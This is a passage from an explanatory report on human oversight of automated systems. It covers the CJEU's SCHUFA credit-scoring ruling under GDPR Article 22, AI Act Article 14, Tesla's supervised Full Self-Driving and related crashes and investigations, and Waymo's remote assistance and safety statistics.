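Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, considered it less clear than the other points whether a score is a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The CJEU concluded that the word was broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. Since the score played a determining role in whether a bank would lend, producing it was itself a decision.

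The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave without investigating it independently. It therefore held only that a score is a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, not that every SCHUFA score is one.

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether section 31 of Germany's data protection act authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not declare the company's business illegal. Section 31 requires, among other things, a scientifically recognised statistical method and bars scores based on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production.

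### Two banks with the same scores

Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 loan applications, with identical scores from the same agency. Each bank treats 200 of the scores as low.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| What staff look at | The score and a suggested answer | The score, payslips, bank statements, rent and the applicant's explanation of old debts |
| Low scorers refused | 196 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
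| Other applicants refused | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |

Bank A closely matches the situation in the judgment. A clerk confirms each refusal, but the score nearly always determines the answer, so producing the score is a decision under Article 22. The clerk's confirmation doesn't change this, because the CJEU looked at whether the agency's calculation was automated.

At Bank B the score probably isn't a decision. It clearly influences the staff, since they refuse low scorers four times as often as other applicants, but they still give loans to 80 low scorers. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", so a bank that refused 75% of low scorers would be harder to classify.

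A refusal rate can also mislead, because a careful loan officer who examines every file will often independently reach the same answer as an accurate score. Cases where the evidence conflicts are more revealing. Suppose an applicant has a steady salary but a low score because of an old phone bill that she has since paid. Bank A refuses her anyway, while an officer at Bank B checks the payment and approves the loan.

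A bank that considers evidence beyond the score still makes automated decisions if software alone evaluates that evidence. If Bank B replaced its loan officers with a program that weighed the same documents, the agency's score might still not determine the outcome, but the bank's own refusals would be automated decisions. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

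### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 rule this out. They require more than a token gesture from a reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For a loan officer, this comes down to four conditions:

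- **Authority.** The officer can approve a low scorer. If every exception needs a manager's signature, the manager may be the only person with real authority.
- **Information.** The officer has evidence besides the score and understands what the score measures. An officer who doesn't know how the agency weighted its factors can't recalculate the score, but can check whether an unpaid debt belongs to the applicant.
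- **Time.** An officer who must clear 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read three months of bank statements.
- **A real possibility of a different outcome.** Officers sometimes depart from the score when the evidence supports it. If they have never done so in thousands of cases, their power to do so may exist only on paper.

The law is less explicit about time and past results than about authority, but both are good evidence of whether a review is genuine.

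Human involvement before a decision also has a different legal effect from human intervention afterwards. If an officer at Bank B genuinely decides, the refusal isn't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 22 still applies to a bank that refuses people automatically under the contract exception, and the bank must have a person reconsider the case if the applicant asks. This review protects only applicants who know they can ask for it and do so.

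### Who should answer for the decision

Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency, not just the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the judgment attracted attention because it extended Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others to use.

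One objection is that this regulates an agency for what its customers do. A 92% chance of repayment leads to a refusal only if a bank decides that 92% is too low, and SCHUFA doesn't make that choice. In the example above, the same score is a decision when the agency sends it to Bank A and probably not when it sends it to Bank B. The agency may not know how either bank uses it. To be safe, it would have to treat all its scores as decisions or require its customers not to rely on them too heavily, and it would be difficult to check whether they complied.

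The CJEU replied that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied information, and a bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision, so neither would have to answer for an automated decision. Even if the bank's refusal did count as automated, OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

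This is a strong argument for making the agency explain and correct its scores. It is a weaker argument for making the agency responsible for the loan decision, because an agency employee who reviews a complaint can fix a wrong entry but can't order a bank to lend. Legislators could instead have made banks get an explanation from the agency and pass it on to applicants, but the CJEU had to work with the existing law. Applicants probably need rights against both the agency and the bank.

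### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR limits certain decisions about people, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 14 applies to a scoring program only if the program meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which a very simple formula might not.

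Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

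The text that activeMind.legal reproduces singles out automation bias in systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which means the EU's legislators saw supportive systems as especially prone to it. But awareness of this bias is a modest requirement, since wrong advice misled even physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial described earlier.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Developers can build in some measures and leave others to the organisation using the system, which the AI Act calls the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), human oversight is also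 meant to address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and record keeping.

These duties fit a bank that runs its own scoring software, but they fit less well when the bank buys scores from an agency, because the agency operates the software and may be both its developer and its deployer. The agency's staff could then be the official overseers, even though automation bias affects the bank's loan officers. A stop button would also do little for an applicant the bank has already refused.

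Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve every output, so a person on the loop could be enough. Article 22 is stricter. Unless an exception applies, a significant decision about a person needs meaningful human involvement before it takes effect. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22.

### The law in December 2026

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to credit scoring. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the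 relevant date can benefit from a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

Article 22 is in force and unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it through a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the bill would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

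National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing text. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. At present, an applicant can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract because a human could have made the decision. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would rule out that argument, but adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This wording would help Bank A justify automated refusals, although applicants could still ask for human intervention. It wouldn't reverse the CJEU's conclusion that a score can be a decision.

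The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Talks on the final law can begin once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that this was due in February.

### The four questions for the two banks

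Assume that the agency uses a locked model.

1. Who selects the action? At Bank A, the score and the bank's cut-off select nearly every answer, even though a clerk confirms it. At Bank B, the loan officer selects it.

2. Who carries it out? Both banks do, by paying out the loan or sending a refusal. The agency does neither.

3. When can a person stop or reverse it? Staff at both banks can step in before the answer goes out, but Bank A's clerks rarely do. Either bank can reconsider a refusal later, though by then the applicant may have lost the flat or car that the loan was for.

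4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? The agency approves updates to its model, and each bank approves changes to its own cut-off and procedures. Bank B's reliance on the score can also grow without anyone approving it. If applications double and the number of loan officers stays the same, they may start following the score to save time. The software would be unchanged, but the score could become a decision under Article 22.

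## Supervised driving with Tesla's software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes without needing the driver's approval for each action. The driver is on the loop and must notice and correct a mistake before the car hits something. They may have two seconds to do so, while the loan officer at Bank B can put a difficult file aside and return to it later. Tesla holds the driver responsible for the car throughout.

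### The SAE levels

Most of the car industry uses the scale that SAE International, an engineering association, publishes in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. The scale has six levels, distinguished by three questions.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver |
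| 1 | The system does one, the driver does the other | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | A person, who must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, under limited conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system |

The fallback is the person or system that must bring the car to safety when the driving system fails or leaves its intended conditions. Those conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, are its operational design domain. A Level 3 system might work only on dry motorways below 60 km/h. A Level 4 taxi may cover only part of one city, but there it must reach a safe stop without help from anyone inside.

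The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver must watch the road throughout and respond to hazards even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3 the driver can look away, because the system must detect when the driver needs to take over and alert them. UN rules for one kind of Level 3 system generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

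SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the last major update to the levels, which clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the update was also meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. SAE International does not appear to have replaced this edition.

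The levels have limits even when people use them correctly. A level describes how a feature divides the work between driver and software, not how well it drives, so software that needs a correction every mile and software that needs one every year can both be Level 2. The scale also leaves out systems that only warn the driver, however much they improve safety. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road, but the level doesn't indicate whether a person can do that for long.

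### What Autopilot and FSD do

Autopilot, Tesla's older system, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. Tesla intended it mainly for highways. FSD can also follow a route through a city, turn at junctions, change lanes and park. Both are Level 2 systems, and Tesla states in its small print that FSD's current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

Under the three-label scheme, FSD is an autonomous agent, although a supervised one, because it doesn't wait for approval. SAE, by contrast, reserves its higher levels for systems that also watch the road on their own. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, FSD is somewhere between level 6, where the computer leaves plenty of time to veto, and level 7, where it acts and reports afterwards, because the driver can always veto but often doesn't have plenty of time to do so.

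Many people now supervise Tesla's software this way. According to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News report on Tesla's third-quarter results, FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier, and was available in nine EU countries.

### Monitoring the driver and taking over

A Level 2 car needs some way to detect whether its driver is paying attention. Tesla's cars can sense small turning forces on the steering wheel and use a cabin camera to estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives warnings and can eventually stop offering the feature. These measures are indirect, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without having seen the cyclist ahead, or look at the road while thinking about work.

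Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has wanted to relax the monitoring. "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," he told shareholders in November 2025. Six months later, Reuters (2026) reported that Tesla had not approved this.

The driver takes over by turning the wheel or pressing the brake. The movement is quick, but first the driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car isn't going to deal with it and decide what to do. Only supervised driving requires the second step, because the driver has to guess whether the software is about to brake and may wait a moment to find out.

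Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (62 mph), or 27.8 metres per second, and the software fails to react to a stationary lorry 120 metres ahead. If the driver brakes hard on a dry road, the car slows by 7 metres per second every second and stops 55 metres after braking begins. The response times below are assumptions.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance travelled in that time | Result |
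|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 42 m | Stops 23 m short of the lorry |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | Hits it at about 58 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 167 m | Hits it at 100 km/h, before any braking |

A warning helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond and brake. A driver who needs three seconds to respond would have to get the warning 138 metres from the lorry, about five seconds before reaching it. A warning one second before impact leaves 28 metres, which is too short a distance to stop in even for a driver who brakes instantly.

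### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of this kind of supervision involved an Uber test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, published its report in 2019.

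The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and moving at 44 mph. It classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled on "bicycle". It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

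The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to act. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, leaving emergency braking to the driver. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

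Volvo's emergency braking was off during the crash because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber rarely checked on them through cabin video, and it had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

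Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Her conduct was plainly dangerous, but Uber's design had no protection against it, even though people who watch a machine for hours predictably get bored and distracted.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

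People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cited research finding that even a motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator who seldom acts also loses practice, as the Polish endoscopists may have, and is less aware of what the system is doing at that moment. But the machine tends to hand over control in unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than normal. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

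Improving the software can still be worthwhile if the number of errors falls faster than the driver's attention. In an example with invented numbers, a person drives 12,000 miles a year with three versions of a system and misses a larger share of its mistakes as they become rarer.

| Distance between dangerous mistakes | Mistakes in a year | Share the driver misses | Missed mistakes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
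| 100 miles | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 miles | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 miles | 1.2 | 30% | 0.36 |

The second version is ten times as reliable as the first but twice as dangerous, because the driver has stopped expecting trouble. The third is safer than both, even though its driver is the least attentive. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to place FSD in such a table, and its position probably differs between a quiet highway and a busy city street.

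### Investigations and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit several emergency vehicles. This led to a 2023 recall, in which Tesla updated its software to better detect inattentive drivers and alert them. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was enough. In May 2026, Reuters counted four active investigations into Autopilot and FSD.

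One of them concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair cameras, FSD's only means of seeing the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, one of which was fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that its cameras were performing badly or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

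Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thought that limits in how Tesla labelled its data could have led the company to report too few crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that can precede a recall.

Another investigation concerns ordinary traffic rules. 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted report from China's Xinhua news agency, reported that it opened in October 2025. NHTSA had 58 reports of Teslas that ran red lights, moved into oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws while using FSD. These included 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Unlike the fog problem, these violations can happen in good weather, when a driver has little reason to expect a mistake. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that NHTSA was also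 looking into how Tesla reports crashes.

Individual crashes can be hard to interpret. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026), published the following month, appears to describe the same crash. If it does, the driver overrode the system before the collision, and the central question is what the driver did and why.

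Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, that Tesla had redacted the details.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

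In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a Model S driver mostly at fault for a pedestrian's death but held Tesla 33% responsible. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology report, puts the award against Tesla at about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict matters for human oversight because a company that makes a person the fallback may have to answer for how it helps or hinders them in that role.

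Tesla appealed the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects more broadly that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry.

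The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. With Tesla's compensatory damages at $43 million, the limit would be about $129 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and there seems to be no later decision.

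### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Critics argue that Tesla's product names encourage drivers to pay less attention than its warnings require. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called the name Full Self-Driving misleading in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive advertising, had brought no case against Tesla by May 2026.

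"Autopilot" is easier to defend as a name for a Level 2 system than "Full Self-Driving", because aircraft autopilots also need pilots. But pilots train for years to supervise an autopilot, and a car buyer may know the word only from films. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", which is an improvement, although "Supervised" contradicts "Full".

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla claims that FSD is much safer than ordinary driving. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* repeats the company's averages:

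| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 5.1 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 699,000 |

The claim of "seven times safer" comes from comparing the first and last rows. But the middle row shows that people driving Teslas without FSD do more than three times better than the US average on this measure. A large part of the sevenfold difference must therefore come from the cars, the drivers, the roads or the way Tesla counts.

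Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Tesla counted its own crashes only when airbags or similar restraints deployed, but compared them with a federal estimate of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that require towing are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla had earlier claimed that its cars were ten times safer with driver assistance. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated that figure using airbag crashes for both groups and found they were about three times safer. Even this does not isolate the software's effect, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most brands have better safety equipment.

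Tesla defends using federal data as the closest available match for severe crashes, but admits that its estimate for the US average could be too high or too low. It considers the comparison within its own fleet more direct. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, reports a major collision rate 40–69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type.

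This comparison is much better, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. If a driver switches it off before a confusing junction, the riskiest part of the trip counts as manual driving. Separating highways from other roads only partly corrects for this, since some city streets are far harder than others. Tesla also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. The senators pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would report it.

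More fundamentally, the figures measure the driver and the software together. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. When a driver prevents a crash this way, the miles still count in FSD's favour. The data are reasonable evidence that supervised FSD can be at least as safe as manual driving in the places where people choose to use it, but very weak evidence about how safe it would be with nobody at the wheel.

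### Where Tesla operates without a person in charge

Tesla runs some taxis with no employee inside, but private owners still have to supervise FSD. The Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. By April 2026, only about a dozen of the more than 40 cars in Austin were fully driverless, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026).

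Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records the start of unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston that April. The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* describes the first launch with no monitor on board from the start, in a small part of Miami. In July, Smart Cities Dive (2026) listed driverless rides in Austin, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. As of December 2026, Tesla therefore most likely has driverless cars in parts of six cities, three in Texas and three in Florida, although it may have added or paused some since the summer. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's permit for the service requires a human driver.

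The service has grown quickly from a small base. Tesla's cars had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres by the end of September, according to 苏's report. On 3 September the company began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater unveiled without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA has asked how Tesla determined that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The agency is also reviewing a petition about speeding in school zones, which would affect about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

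Reuters' sources described months of filming and labelling in Austin to prepare the software for particular streets. If they are right, success there is fairly weak evidence that the same software could drive unsupervised on a road Tesla hasn't prepared for.

### The four questions for supervised driving

1. Who selects the action? The driver picks the destination, and FSD selects nearly every movement on the way. The driver selects an action only by overriding the software.

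2. Who carries it out? FSD does, until the driver takes over.

3. When can a person stop or reverse it? The driver can intervene at any moment, but the useful time may be shorter than the time they need to understand the danger. They can undo a wrong turn, but not a collision.

4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? FSD doesn't learn from each trip on its own. Tesla collects video from its cars, employees label it, and the company trains and releases new versions. In the US, Tesla can release an update without NHTSA's prior approval, and the agency can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. Former employees told Reuters that each update improved some behaviour and worsened other behaviour. A driver who has learned where the old version makes mistakes may therefore be watching for the wrong ones after an update.

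## Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In November, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the service covered 15 US cities. The cars are Level 4 vehicles, so the software drives and also serves as the fallback, and no employee watches each car ready to take over. People still respond to the cars' requests for help, repair them, write their software and sometimes order them off the road.

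### From sensing to control

Suppose a passenger orders a ride across Phoenix. The car repeats four steps many times a second, although a single neural network may handle more than one of them:

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) locate the objects around the car. They pick up a cyclist ahead and a delivery van parked beyond her.
2. Prediction. The software estimates where everything could be in the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably move left to get round the van.
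3. Planning. The software chooses a path and a speed. Here it slows down to let the cyclist go first.
4. Control. The software turns the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

If the cyclist stops behind the van instead, the next prediction and the plan both change. The passenger chooses the destination and can have the car pull over, but makes no driving decisions.

Further on, a lorry blocks the lane, and a worker has put out cones in a pattern the software can't interpret with confidence. The car stops and sends a request to Waymo's remote assistance staff. One of them looks at the scene and suggests a path around the lorry, and the software checks that path against what the sensors currently detect. Waymo has published a video of a similar case, in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

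Waymo's cars have duplicate computers and sensors, so that if one fails, the rest can still bring the car to the side of the road. In a February 2026 letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that it had also designed each car to pull over after a crash, whether or not remote staff have confirmed the crash, and to find a safe place to stop if the car can't keep a stable connection.

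Sometimes a car can't reach a safe place to stop, and stopping in a fast lane endangers everyone behind it. For this situation, Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes, while in remote assistance the person supplies information or advice and the software keeps control of the car. Waymo says it has only ever used remote assistance, though its 2 mph tool is close to remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a robotaxi that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

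The distinction matters because signals take time to travel. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and the driver's command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres before the command arrives, even if the driver reacts instantly. The same delay hardly matters when the car is stationary and a remote worker is confirming whether a road is closed.

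Waymo's letter gave these details of its remote assistance:

| | Waymo's answer, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff on duty | About 70 worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the staff in each country |
| Typical signal delay, one way | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Average time from request to advice | "A matter of seconds" |
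| Frequency of requests | Withheld as a trade secret |

Staff work from a shared pool rather than monitoring particular cars. Each request goes to someone with the right certification, who answers it and returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean. A more experienced team, based entirely in the US, handles collisions, deals with police and arranges towing.

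The cars send some requests even when the software could proceed on its own, and Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. It also says that requests per mile have fallen, but without the actual rate, it is hard to know how much the service depends on people. The 70 people answering requests, one for every 43 cars, could give 140 answers a minute if each answer took 30 seconds. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week at the time, or about 40 a minute, so the staffing is consistent with anything from almost no answers to more than three per ride.

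Markey made this complaint in his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which was based on replies from Waymo and six other companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. The report also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. These staff need a local driving licence but not an American one. The report argued that the longer signal delay could leave them giving advice based on an out-of-date view of the road.

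Waymo replied that its overseas staff train on US road rules, and that the software keeps driving while it waits and can reject advice that no longer fits. That is a reasonable answer on delay, since an extra 100 milliseconds adds little to an exchange that lasts several seconds. Waymo also cited a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which found that the programme followed industry best practice and met the definition of remote assistance. The audit doesn't establish how often the cars use this assistance, and Waymo could publish a rate per thousand miles without revealing much about how its software works.

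### The safety record

Waymo regularly publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million).

The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The 95% confidence intervals are approximate. They are based on Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because humans drive so many more miles.

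| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because the figures imply only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and lists it as unknown if it can't get one in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction only from 95% to 90%.

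The reductions vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the numbers were 93 and 7. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these instead of 169. They include cases where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, which its software has less power to prevent, though some of these may have happened after the Waymo stopped unexpectedly.

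This is much better evidence about autonomous driving than Tesla's figures for FSD, because nobody at the wheel was correcting the software's mistakes.

### What the comparison leaves out

The figures cover only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways to compare its crash rate there, so the 95% reduction is of little use in judging the freeway problems that led California to act in November 2026.

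The reduction in injury crashes also varies widely by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, where dense traffic causes more crashes. Waymo's own rate is fairly similar everywhere, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts each benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which is fairer than using a national average, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day.

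Waymo must report even minor contact to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may be slightly biased against its cars.

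Some people would prefer a stricter benchmark than the human average, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in old cars. Beating that average doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Its study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection about old cars. Injury claims were 90% lower than for human drivers of recent models, and 92% lower than for all human drivers.

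Hawkins, the transportation editor of The Verge, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo says that outsiders can reproduce its results from public crash reports and downloadable files, and that journals have peer-reviewed its methods. Those are good reasons to trust the counts, but the comparison excludes crashes between two other vehicles if neither touched the Waymo that provoked the crash, as well as illegal or disruptive driving that hurts no one.

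### Why deaths take longer to assess

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Suppose human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would average about 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but it would have a 7% chance of having none. Even having no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

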